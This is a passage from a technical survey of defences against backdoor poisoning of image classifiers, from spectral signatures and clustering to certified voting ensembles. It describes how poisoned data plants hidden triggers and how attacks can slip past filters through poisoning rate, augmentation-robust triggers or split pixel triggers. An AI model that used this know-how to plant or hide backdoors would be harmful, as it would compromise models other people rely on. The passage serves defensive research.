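A filter that uses only the loss can confuse difficult clean images with poisoned ones. *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense* (BSD; Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines the loss with a judgement about what an image shows. BSD also splits the dataset, but it needs no clean images to start. The earlier method in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) starts with ten clean images per class, or 100 in total for CIFAR-10.

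BSD's semantic split uses open set recognition, which decides whether an input belongs to any of the classes a model knows. For example, a horse image with a trigger patch does not belong to the airplane class, even if a network has learned to label it an airplane. The other split uses loss statistics from a model the researchers call altruistic. Shen and colleagues argue that a defence should make full use of the target label, which is relatively easy to obtain, and of clean images that are hard to learn.

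They report that BSD beats existing defences by more than 20% in average defence effectiveness rating (DER). This score is usually defined as

DER = (1 + fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy) / 2

where a negative fall counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 50%. If the lead is 20 percentage points and accuracy is equal, BSD's average ASR is 40 points lower than that of its rivals. A gap this large suggests that the rivals failed badly against some attacks, since the best existing defences already reduce many standard attacks to about 1%.

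The two splits should complement each other. The semantic split can catch a mislabelled horse that the network is slow to learn, and the loss split can catch a correctly labelled airplane whose trigger the network learns quickly. A clean-label attack with a trigger the network learns slowly would be harder for both to catch, because the image belongs to its labelled class and its loss does little to distinguish it from clean images.

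### When the label is correct

The argument for learning without labels assumes that the attacker's labels are false. In a clean-label attack such as SIG, which adds stripes to images of airplanes, the labels are correct, so discarding them removes no false information. In DBD's second stage, a striped airplane has a low loss because it looks like an airplane, so it is likely to keep its label. The third stage trains the whole network on that labeled image, and nothing prevents the network from learning to associate the stripes with the airplane label.

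DBD's success against CLB seems to contradict this, but Huang and colleagues have a plausible explanation. CLB's distorted airplanes resemble other classes to a network, so their correct labels look wrong. The half of the data that DBD kept contained only 13 of these images, compared with 625 in an average random half. The poisoned images in an attack without such a distortion would not stand out in this way.

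When Zhu and colleagues tested DBD, it did much worse against some clean-label attacks. SIG succeeded 98% of the time on a 12-class subset of ImageNet but only 1.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, where the stripes were fainter. CLB succeeded 91% of the time with the weaker distortion and 15% with the stronger one. This difference fits Huang and colleagues' explanation, since a weaker distortion makes fewer labels look wrong.

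It is less clear why the weaker version of CLB had an ASR of only 0.01% in the original tests. The amount of poison may have differed. Zhu and colleagues state a poisoning rate of 10%, which on CIFAR-10 would mean altering every image of the target class, airplane. But their undefended model was 95% accurate, which would be surprising if all its training images of airplanes had been altered.

Their own method did better, with an ASR of about 1% or less on every clean-label attack they tried. The Victim picks out images that are easy to learn, whether their labels are right or wrong. It may therefore work against clean-label attacks, which DBD can't stop, provided the network learns the trigger early.

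### Backdoors in unlabelled data

Attackers can also poison features learned without labels. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) added a patch to a small share of the unlabelled training images. When they later put the patch on other images, the model often misclassified them as the target category.

A trigger is most dangerous to contrastive learning if it survives the method's cropping, flipping and colour changes. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) used a faint repeating pattern that covers the whole image, so that even a small crop contains some of it. They added it only to images of the target class, such as airplanes. When the network learns to match two altered copies of an airplane image, it partly matches the airplane in one copy with the pattern in the other,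 and so learns similar features for both. A horse with the same pattern then has features like those of an airplane, and a classifier trained on correct labels will classify it as an airplane.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this attack succeeded between 62% and 85% of the time, depending on the self-supervised method. SimCLR, which DBD uses, had the highest rate. A patch in a fixed corner succeeded about 11% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while a patch in random positions succeeded between 33% and 53% of the time. Contrastive learning therefore defends well against a corner patch, but good results on BadNets-style tests do not carry over to every trigger.

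Huang and colleagues tested DBD against an attacker who knew about it. The attacker trained a self-supervised network and optimised a trigger covering the whole image, so that poisoned images would form a separate cluster in that network's features. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without a defence and 1.0% against DBD. Huang and colleagues suggest that the trigger failed because the defender trained a new network with different weights. Li and colleagues' repeating pattern does not have this weakness, because it is not fitted to a particular network.

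DBD's third stage is similarly vulnerable because its unlabelled half may contain poisoned images. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) describes attacks by someone who can alter unlabelled images but controls no labels. The attacker chooses images to which the network is likely to give the target label, then makes their real content hard to recognise. When the network assigns that label, it learns to rely on the trigger to predict it. The attacks were consistently effective when the changes to the images were moderate and the triggers survived the usual image augmentations. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022) also examines backdoor attacks on semi-supervised learning.

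## Do poisoned examples stand apart in the network's features?

When a network is trained with labels, poisoned images often form a separate group in its features. In Huang and colleagues' maps of CIFAR-10, the BadNets images had their own cluster. The separability assumption is that poisoned and clean images with the target label generally form distinct groups in a trained network's features. If so, a trainer can look for a second group inside each class and remove it, whether or not the network learned those images first.

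Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give one reason to expect poisoned examples to stand apart in the network's features. The trigger is a strong clue to the label, so training amplifies the network's response to it. In raw pixels, they found the signal too weak to detect. A second reason is that a horse image with a trigger patch still looks like a horse, even when it is labeled "airplane". Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, point out that the network arrives at "airplane" from the features of a horse plus the trigger, not from the features of an airplane.

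Training can also make poisoned and clean images of the target class more similar in the network's features, because the final layer has to give both groups the same label. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) starts from the observation that a backdoored model tends to place the two groups in similar areas of its feature space.

### Spectral signatures

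The method of Tran and colleagues looks for the direction in which the features of a class vary most, on the theory that a hidden second group will stretch the class in that direction:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset.
2. For each label, collect the features of all images with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred features vary most, known as the top singular vector.
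4. Give each image the score ((f(x) − f̄) · v)², where f(x) is its features and f̄ is the class average.
5. Remove the 1.5ε images with the highest scores from each class, where ε is an assumed upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose a network has only two features, and eight images have the label "airplane". Their average is (5, 5).

| Image | Features | After centring | Score |
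|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | (6, 2) | (1, −3) | 2 |
| Clean 2 | (2, 6) | (−3, 1) | 2 |
| Clean 3 | (5, 4) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| Clean 4 | (4, 5) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Clean 5 | (3, 4) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
| Clean 6 | (4, 3) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| Poisoned 1 | (9, 7) | (4, 2) | 18 |
| Poisoned 2 | (7, 9) | (2, 4) | 18 |

The points vary most along the rising diagonal, so v is (1, 1)/√2 and the score of a centred point (a, b) is (a + b)²/2. With ε = 2, the method removes three images: both poisoned ones and one clean one.

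The trainer has to supply ε without knowing the poisoning rate. With ε = 4, the method would remove six of the eight images. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 500, it removes 750 images from each class, or 7,500 in all, even if the dataset is clean. If the airplane class contains 2,500 poisoned images, at least 1,750 of them will remain.

Tran and colleagues also prove when the two groups are far enough apart. Let r be the poisoned share of the class, d the distance between the centres of the two groups, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The second group adds r(1 − r)d² to the variance along the line between the centres. If r is below a half and

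d² ≥ 6σ²/r

then v lies close enough to that line for some cut-off to miss less than a share r of the poisoned images while flagging less than a share r of the clean ones. In a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, the airplane class has 2,500 poisoned images out of 7,500, and d must be at least 4.2σ. At a rate of 0.3%, it has 150 out of 5,150, and d must be at least 14.4σ.

The researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class of CIFAR-10, with a single pixel or a small X or L shape as the trigger. Without a defence, the network classified between 74% and 99.9% of triggered images from the source class as the target class. One round of filtering usually left zero or a few poisoned images, and 57 at worst. The retrained networks had an attack success rate within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when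 the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets", which makes the clean features more varied. Researchers are still tuning the method for other kinds of data, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) does this for program code.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, a method from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, reduces each image's features to ten numbers and splits every class into two groups with k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres. K-means produces two groups whether or not the class contains poison, so the trainer needs a rule for deciding whether either group is poisoned.

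One way to tell whether a class is poisoned is to compare the sizes of its two groups. In the tests, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data, but the scores of clean and poisoned classes overlapped slightly. The most reliable method was to train a new network without the suspect group and see how it classifies the excluded images. If it classifies most of the excluded "airplanes" as horses, they are probably poisoned.

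The clustering was almost perfect on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. In the film reviews, the trigger was the made-up word "travelerthehorse" at the end of a positive review labelled as negative. All three datasets are easy, and the poison made up at least 10% of the target class. The retraining rule would also treat a group of striped airplanes from a clean-label attack such as SIG as clean, because the new network would probably classify them as airplanes.

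### Too much poison, or too little

A high poisoning rate can defeat both activation clustering and spectral signatures. In a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 that targets the airplane class, a 10% rate adds 5,000 images from other classes to the 5,000 real airplanes. At any higher rate, the poisoned group is larger, so a rule that discards the smaller group removes the real airplanes. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* reports this failure for activation clustering. Spectral signatures have the same problem. If r is the poisoned fraction of the class and d is the distance between the two groups' centres, the poisoned centre is (1 − r)d from the class average and the clean centre is rd from it. Once r exceeds a half, the clean images tend to get the higher scores.

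Low poisoning rates cause a different failure. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that spectral signatures stopped working against a single-pixel trigger with between 64 and 256 poisoned images. An attack with 125 poisoned images succeeded 63% of the time on an undefended network. In this range, the filter raised the attack success rate because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones.

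This happens because clean features vary much more in some directions than in others. If the first two clean images in the example were at (8, 0) and (0, 8), the average would still be (5, 5), but the points would vary most along the falling diagonal. Those two clean images would score 32 each and the poisoned ones only 2 each, so removing the three highest-scoring images would remove at most one poisoned image.

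SPECTRE, the defence that Hayase and colleagues propose, whitens the features, which means rescaling them so that the clean ones vary equally in every direction. In the altered example, the clean images have a standard deviation of 0.58 along the rising diagonal and 3.3 along the falling one. Each poisoned image is therefore 9.8 standard deviations from the clean average along the rising diagonal, while the two unusual clean images are only 1.7 away along the falling one.

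A trainer cannot calculate these figures directly without knowing which images are clean. SPECTRE estimates them with robust statistics, methods whose results change only slightly when a minority of the data points are bad. The guarantee for these methods assumes that the clean features follow a normal distribution and that there are many more images than the square of the number of features. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class and the network had 4,096 features, so SPECTRE first reduces the features to a much smaller number, which it chooses automatically.

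SPECTRE then scores each image by its position along several leading directions, weighted by how much the whitened features vary in each. This helps against an attacker who divides the poison into groups, gives each group a different coloured pixel, and uses all the pixels together at test time. With two pixels, such an attack succeeded 91% of the time while most of its poison evaded spectral signatures. SPECTRE's score missed 30 of 250 poisoned images in one two-pixel test and 5 of 62 in a three-pixel test. The second result is impressive because 62 images are only about 0.12% of the dataset. However, SPECTRE removes 1.5 times as many images as are assumed to be poisoned, so, like spectral signatures, it needs an estimate of that number.

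Whitening can amplify a difference between the features of poisoned and clean examples only if one exists. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on 100 poisoned images mixed with 800 clean ones. For most pairs of classes, the method found none of the poisoned images, even with the target class known, because their features hardly differed from those of the clean images.

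### Does training on one group help with another?

Distance between features is an indirect sign of a backdoor. In *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) instead use the images' effect on training. Training on pictures of horses helps a network classify other pictures of horses, but training on patched horses labelled "airplane" does not.

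For two sets of images S and T, they define

E(S | T) = expected error rate on S after training on a random share α of S and T combined

E(S) is the same quantity without T. The set T is incompatible with S if E(S) ≤ E(S | T), that is, if adding T does not lower the error. Suppose a network trained on half of the clean images gets 8% of the clean images wrong, and this rises to 10% when patched horses are added to the pool. The patched horses are then incompatible with the clean images. The share α is usually a quarter or a half, since a network that trained on every image could memorise them.

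Suppose that the clean and poisoned images are incompatible in both directions, and that the same is true of all their subsets. Jin and colleagues prove that the smallest set with the lowest possible E(S) then lies entirely within one of the two groups. This result has limited use because that set can be a single image, which a network trained on it will normally classify correctly. The stronger version of the theorem requires strict incompatibility, where adding the other group raises the error rate rather than just failing to lower it. Every set with the lowest error, including the largest, then comes from one group. A trainer could remove the largest set, search the remaining images again, and end up with sets that are each entirely clean or entirely poisoned.

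Testing every subset of 50,000 images is infeasible, so the practical method is an approximate search called inverse self-paced learning, which the theorem does not cover. The search trains a network on a random share of the data, keeps the images with the lowest loss, trains further on a random share of those, and repeats this with a smaller and smaller set. It then sets the final group aside and starts again on the rest. Khaddaj and colleagues also included this method in their comparison.

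To decide which groups are clean, the method trains one network on each group and tests it on all the groups. If the network correctly classifies more than half of a group's images, that group receives one vote for every image the network trained on. A group counts as clean if its votes total more than half the number of images in the dataset. The method identifies every group correctly if each one is purely clean or purely poisoned, most of the data is clean, and networks trained on clean groups classify most clean images correctly and at least half of the poisoned ones incorrectly. The trainer does not have to guess the poisoning rate.

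Jin and colleagues first checked whether poisoned data is incompatible with clean data. As they added more poisoned images, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell for every poisoned dataset they tested. In dirty-label attacks, accuracy fell mostly in the class the poisoned images came from. For example, patched airplanes labelled "bird" caused the network to mistake ordinary airplanes for birds.

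They then tested the whole defence in 165 scenarios on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, and brought the ASR below 1% in 134 of them. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 91%, compared with 93% for a network trained on clean data. Most scenarios poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of a single class, or 0.5% to 2% of CIFAR-10. Against small patches that made the network mistake one class for another, the defence succeeded in 22 of 24 CIFAR-10 scenarios. The best of three older methods, which included spectral signatures and activation clustering, succeeded in five.

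The defence succeeded less often when more of the training data was poisoned, in 50 of 55 scenarios at the lowest poisoning rate and 36 of 55 at the highest. It also failed in half of the CIFAR-10 scenarios where the trigger was an 8-by-8-pixel picture such as a copyright sign.

It succeeded against 41 of 45 clean-label attacks, but all of these attacks distorted the images heavily before adding the trigger. A network trained on clean data would probably recognise an undistorted airplane with a trigger on it, so the vote would accept the poisoned group. This fits the comparison by Khaddaj and colleagues, where inverse self-paced learning did worse against two clean-label attacks that didn't distort the images.

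### Images that react strongly to rotation

Another way to use features is to change an image and see how far its features move. Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, measure

Δ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²

where τ(x) is the image after a rotation and an affine transformation, which can shift, stretch or slant it. In a backdoored network, poisoned horses, ships and frogs lie close together because the trigger dominates their features. After the transformation the trigger no longer works, and each image moves back towards its true class. Clean images move too, but not as far.

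The filter trains a network on the whole dataset for a few epochs and ranks the images by Δ. It presumes that the lowest 20% are clean and the highest 5% are poisoned, and leaves the other 75% undecided. Two defences use this split:

- D-BR ("distinguishment and backdoor removal") repairs a backdoored network. It alternates an epoch of unlearning on the suspect images with an epoch of ordinary training on the presumed clean ones.
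- D-ST ("distinguishment and secure training") trains a new network. It learns features by contrastive learning, as DBD does, but also uses the labels of the presumed clean images to draw members of the same class together. It then trains the final layer on the presumed clean images, with a weak unlearning term for the suspects.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, seven attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded on average 0.3% of the time against D-BR and 1.2% against D-ST. Clean accuracy was 92.4% with D-BR and 91.7% with D-ST, compared with 92.5% without a defence. Both methods stopped SIG, which DBD failed to stop in the same tests. D-ST's choice of labels was essential, because SIG succeeded 99.8% of the time when Chen and colleagues let the contrastive stage use every label.

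When D-BR ranked the images by spectral signatures instead of Δ, it failed against BadNets, Blend and the label-consistent attack (CLB), with an attack success rate higher than the clean accuracy. The high poisoning rate may partly explain this, because the target class had about as many poisoned images as clean ones.

The fixed percentages are a weakness at low poisoning rates. If only 0.3% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, the suspect set of 2,500 images is at least 94% clean. How well the filter works also depends on the trigger. When Zhao and Wressnegger tested D-ST on traffic signs with a WaNet attack at a 10% poisoning rate, exactly 10% of the images it classified as clean were poisoned, no better than a random choice.

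### Images that resist adversarial perturbation

MeCa relies on poisoned images resisting adversarial perturbation better than clean ones do. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, show that this is true of some attacks but not of others. The two researchers, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, use this in a defence called A-ABL:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs.
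2. Perturb every image in the direction that raises its loss, changing each colour value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Discard the images whose loss stays low.
3. Train a new network on the rest with adversarial training, using perturbations of up to 8.

The cut-off in step 2 comes from Otsu's method, which divides a set of numbers where the two resulting groups differ most, so the trainer does not have to choose a percentage. Step 3 finds the network weights θ that minimise the average over all remaining images of

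max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ within the limit

where L is the loss on the image x with label y. The network therefore has to get each image right even after the worst small change the training program can find.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The SSBA attack adds a different, nearly invisible pattern to each image. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for CLB, which poisoned half of the target class.

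| Attack | Poison left after step 2 | ASR, ordinary training on what is left | ASR, adversarial training on all the data | ASR, A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.13 | 4.53 | 100.00 | 1.26 |
| Trojan | 0.06 | 1.56 | 100.00 | 1.44 |
| CLB | 0.00 | 0.63 | 99.97 | 0.59 |
| Input-aware | 0.32 | 99.93 | 99.83 | 6.88 |
| Blend | 10.04 | 99.95 | 3.37 | 2.59 |
| SSBA | 10.49 | 100.00 | 7.57 | 4.94 |
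| WaNet | 11.52 | 98.60 | 3.61 | 3.31 |

The filter does nothing against Blend, SSBA and WaNet, because their poisoned images are as easy to perturb as clean ones. But adversarial training stops these three attacks by itself, since a network cannot rely on a trigger that the perturbations keep disrupting. Adversarial training fails against patches, which survive the perturbations and so look like reliable features, but the filter removes nearly all the patched images. Stopping the input-aware attack takes both steps. About 130 of its poisoned images got through the filter, enough for the backdoor to work almost every time after ordinary training.

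A-ABL also worked at a poisoning rate of 1%, where the highest ASR was 4.3%. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests at that rate, the gap in ordinary loss between clean and BadNets images disappeared, which is a problem for defences that rely on early learning. The gap in loss after perturbation remained.

A-ABL's main drawback is lower accuracy. It averaged 82.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images, about ten points below ordinary training. On Tiny-ImageNet it averaged 41.7%, while ordinary training on the filtered data reached about 57%. Nearly all of this loss comes from adversarial training, which also takes many times as long as ordinary training because it computes a ten-step perturbation for every image in every epoch. In return, the CIFAR-10 network classified 47% of test images correctly under perturbations of up to 8. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a trainer should want this protection anyway, but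 ten points is a large loss for a trainer who doesn't.

### Fragile to one change, robust to another

D-ST flags images if rotating them changes the network's response a lot, while A-ABL discards images if a small perturbation barely changes it. Both methods can correctly flag the same image because rotations and small perturbations affect a trigger differently.

A BadNets trigger can be a 3-by-3 patch of black and white pixels in the corner of a 32-by-32 image, with its centre 20.5 pixels from the middle. Rotating the image by 10 degrees moves the patch 3.6 pixels, more than its own width, and pushes its centre past the edge, but a horse in the middle is still easy to recognise. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) exploits the same weakness by flipping or scaling each image before a trained model classifies it, which changes the trigger's position and appearance. A perturbation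 of 2 brightness levels, however, barely affects a patch whose black and white pixels are 255 levels apart.

Small perturbations can disrupt a Blend overlay more easily. With a mask value of 0.1, the overlay changes each pixel by at most about 25 levels, and a perturbation can counteract it across the whole image. The perturbation's shape also matters. Pu and colleagues found that most Blend images were stable under MeCa's perturbation, probably because that perturbation covers only part of the image and leaves the rest of the overlay intact.

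Triggers can also survive rotation or cropping if the training images included them in that form. Most trainers randomly crop and flip their images, and Zhao and Wressnegger note that most attacks withstand this. When they split a BadNets dataset using stronger automatic image alterations instead of adversarial perturbation, the filter kept at most 22% of the images, and between 6% and 9% of those were poisoned. An attacker who expected a rotation test could rotate the poisoned images by various angles before releasing the dataset, so that the network learns to recognise the trigger at any of those angles.

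## Can robustness to poisoning be proved?

Researchers can prove that a prediction withstands poisoning, but so far only against attacks much smaller than most in the tests above. Such a proof, called a certificate, guarantees that a model's prediction for a particular input would stay the same if someone inserted or deleted up to r training examples. The guarantee holds whatever those examples contain, so it covers every trigger and both dirty-label and clean-label attacks.

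A certificate does not require a clean reference set. It proves that training on any dataset within r changes of the trainer's dataset would lead to the same prediction. If the attacker made at most r changes, the original clean dataset is one of these, so training on it would have led to that prediction too. The trainer doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned. Every defence has to assume something, and this one assumes a limit on the number of changes.

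### Voting across separate parts

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by making sure that each training example can influence only one vote. Their method, DPA, has three steps:

1. Compute a whole number h from each training example, such as the sum of its pixel values. Divide h by k and use the remainder to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate network on each part.
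3. Let every network vote on the input, and return the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, the class that comes first in the numbering wins.

Which part an example goes into depends only on the example itself, so inserting a new one doesn't move any of the others. Training also has to be repeatable, so that a part with the same contents always produces the same network. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

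Suppose the winning class has a votes and its closest rival has b. One insertion or deletion changes one part and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the rival, which reduces the lead by two. After r changes the lead is still at least a − b − 2r, so the prediction is safe for any r up to

r = (a − b − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would not. With several rivals, the smallest result counts. The proof allows for the possibility that a single poisoned image gives the attacker complete control of a network.

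For example, a trainer could divide CIFAR-10 into 250 parts of about 200 images each and train one network on each part. For a picture of a horse, 150 networks vote "horse", 60 vote "airplane" and 40 vote for other classes. Changing 45 votes could at worst produce a tie at 105 each, so the certificate is 45 if "horse" wins ties and 44 if "airplane" does.

Altering an image in place counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered image may end up in a different part. A certificate of 45 therefore covers only 22 altered images. The attacks in the running example alter 150 or 2,500 images, which count as 300 or 5,000 changes. With 250 parts, even a unanimous vote has a certificate of only 125. A certificate of 300 would require at least 600 parts, with about 83 images in each.

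### What the certificate means for a triggered image

Each input has its own certificate, so the one for an ordinary horse picture does not apply to the same picture with a patch on it. Suppose the patched picture gets 130 votes for "horse" and 80 for "airplane", which gives it a certificate of 25 changes or slightly fewer. If the attacker made no more changes than that to the dataset, networks trained on the clean version would have given the same answer.

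That answer could still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that the protection against backdoors assumes the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. A large patch might fool such a model by hiding most of the horse, and some natural objects, such as the tennis ball mentioned earlier, can change an ordinary model's prediction.

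A wrong answer can have a high certificate if the attack is larger than the certificate. An attacker who poisons 2,500 images puts about ten in each of the 250 parts. If nearly all the networks learn the trigger, the patched horse might get 240 votes for "airplane" and 10 for "horse". The certificate would be a valid 115, since no 115 changes could reverse the result, but the attacker made 2,500. The trainer therefore needs some outside reason to believe that the attack was small, such as a limit on how many images any one supplier provided.

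A certificate also does not guarantee accuracy on clean images. A model that labels every image "airplane" never changes its prediction, however many training examples the attacker alters. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of clean test images for which the prediction is correct and has a certificate of at least a given size.

### The price in accuracy

More parts allow larger certificates, but each network has less data to learn from. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Levine and Feizi's ensemble classified 70% correctly with 50 parts, 56% with 250, and 45% with 1,000. With 50 parts, half of all test images were both classified correctly and certified against nine changes. With 250 parts, half were classified correctly and certified against five.

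The method works much better on handwritten digits, where a network trained on 50 images is right 77% of the time. With the 60,000 training images split into 1,200 parts, the ensemble was 96% accurate, and half of the test images had correct predictions that were certified not to change under 448 changes to the training set.

DPA can certify predictions against many more changes if the attacker can change only labels. The images can then be trusted, so all the networks can share features learned from the whole dataset without labels, much as in DBD. With 1,000 parts, this version of DPA was 89% accurate on CIFAR-10 and could certify half of the test images against 392 label changes. It cannot certify any prediction against a patch, because a single altered image could affect the shared features and therefore every vote.

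*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) develops exact certificates of robustness to label changes. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates bounds on the training process. On handwritten digits, this took a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours to train the networks for DPA.

### Larger certificates from overlapping parts and second votes

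DPA's certificate assumes that every change to the dataset takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the rival. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reduces this worst case by using each example to train several networks. Finite aggregation divides the dataset into k·d small pieces, trains k·d networks, and gives each piece to d of them. As in DPA, each network trains on 1/k of the data and each example reaches 1/k of the networks. But the d networks that share a piece usually don't all vote for the winner, so an attacker who controls them gains less.

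In the horse example, 60% of the votes are for "horse" and 24% for "airplane". If the networks sharing each piece voted in the same proportions, one change would reduce the lead by 1 + 0.60 − 0.24 = 1.36 votes on the original scale of 250, instead of 2. The certificate would rise from 45 to 66 changes. The real gain is smaller because the certificate must hold even if the attacker picks the most damaging pieces.

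*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second vote to use the networks that voted for losing classes. In it, every network votes for whichever of the top two classes it scores higher. If 30 of the 40 networks that voted for other classes score "horse" above "airplane", the second vote is 180 to 70, a lead of 110 instead of 90. The certificate also has to rule out attacks that change which two classes reach the second round.

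Run-off voting works with either DPA or finite aggregation. Rezaei and colleagues also tested it with a version of DPA that trains several networks on each part and averages their scores. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Method | Parts (k) | Networks | 10 changes | 20 changes | 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 50 | 46.44 | 19.36 | 0 |
| Finite aggregation | 50 | 1,600 | 50.31 | 19.93 | 0 |
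| DPA with averaging and run-off | 50 | 1,600 | 61.51 | 47.61 | 0 |
| DPA | 250 | 250 | 44.31 | 34.01 | 13.55 |
| Finite aggregation | 250 | 4,000 | 46.52 | 37.56 | 15.79 |
| Finite aggregation with run-off | 250 | 4,000 | 48.33 | 40.71 | 20.52 |

The zeros follow from the limit of k/2, since 50 parts cannot certify more than 25 changes. The highest figure for ten changes, 61.51%, covers only five altered images, or 0.01% of the dataset. This figure is also somewhat puzzling, because doubling the networks per part from 16 to 32 raised it from 52.71%, while the same doubling changed the result on traffic signs by only 0.1 points. Something other than the number of networks may also have changed.

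The extra networks take a long time to train. With 250 parts, Rezaei and colleagues needed about 3 hours on one graphics processor for DPA and 47 hours for finite aggregation. Run-off voting itself adds no training.

Bagging, an older technique, trains each network on a random sample of the dataset, so one example may appear in several samples. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) showed that bagging also provides certificates in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. These certificates are probabilistic because nobody can train a network on every possible sample, so the vote has to be estimated. According to Wang and colleagues, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with such random sampling was below 40% for 10 poisoned examples and below 25% for 20, with a 0.1% chance of error. That is worse than DPA, although the bagging certificates cover a somewhat broader kind of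 attack.

### Hiding the attacker's changes in noise

The guarantee from randomised smoothing requires a limit on how much the attacker changes the images, rather than on how many they change. The method was first used to protect models from small changes to test images. It takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the copies look almost the same with or without the change, so the vote can't shift much.

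*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extends this to backdoors by adding noise to the whole training set many times and training a classifier on each noisy copy. This takes a lot of compute because every classifier trains on the full dataset, whereas each of DPA's networks trains on a small part.

The certificates also cover only very small changes. Levine and Feizi, commenting on the 2020 version, note that its certificate applies only when the labels are unchanged and that it limits the total change across all training images. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, so turning one pixel from black to white has size 1. On a set of 13,007 handwritten digits, the largest certified size was 2. Turning a 3-by-3 patch from black to white in a single training image has size 3, which exceeds that limit. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via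 Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also found that smoothing with additive noise was possible in theory but had limited effect.

Differential privacy also uses noise. Its original purpose is to prevent a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in the training set, which requires that no single example affects the model much. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D' that differ by one example and any set B of possible results,

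P(B | D) ≤ e^ε · P(B | D') + δ

The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update.

Suppose δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, and 90% of the models that this random training could produce classify an image as a horse. Each change to the dataset can multiply the combined probability of all other answers by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. Sixteen changes can therefore raise it from 10% to at most 49.5%, so "horse" keeps its majority and the certificate covers 16 changes. With ε = 1, which needs less noise, the certificate covers only one change.

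*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives tighter certificates by using the best δ for every value of ε instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. It also shows that an earlier analysis of DP-SGD did not fully account for the combined effect of several changes. Mistakes of this kind in a proof can make a published certificate wrong.

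The same paper also adds noise to the test image, so it can certify a prediction against training changes and a small trigger together. This extends the guarantee from the plain horse to the horse with the trigger, which DPA alone cannot do. The paper describes earlier joint certificates, including BagFlip, as limited to particular kinds of attack and to discrete features. Its own certificates require training many models and cover only very faint triggers. One test on handwritten digits allowed a change of size 0.2 to the test image, one fifteenth the size of the nine-pixel patch.

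### How large could certificates become?

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, where n is the number of clean examples the most efficient learning method needs to classify an input accurately. The exact limit may differ by a constant factor. The conjecture assumes that the attacker can insert and delete examples and knows how the clean data is distributed.

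The reasoning resembles the two-worlds argument. Suppose two possible sources of data require different answers for the same input but differ in only a share s of their examples. A learner needs on the order of 1/s examples to tell the sources apart. An attacker can make a dataset of N examples from one source look like it came from the other by changing about s·N of them, which is about N/n if n is about 1/s.

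The paper proves the conjecture for several simplified problems. In one, the images are already sorted perfectly into k groups and the learner only has to match each name to its group. This takes on the order of k examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the data is enough to defeat any defence. The paper proves the same relationship for a problem where every label must be memorised separately, and for classes whose points form round, normally distributed clouds.

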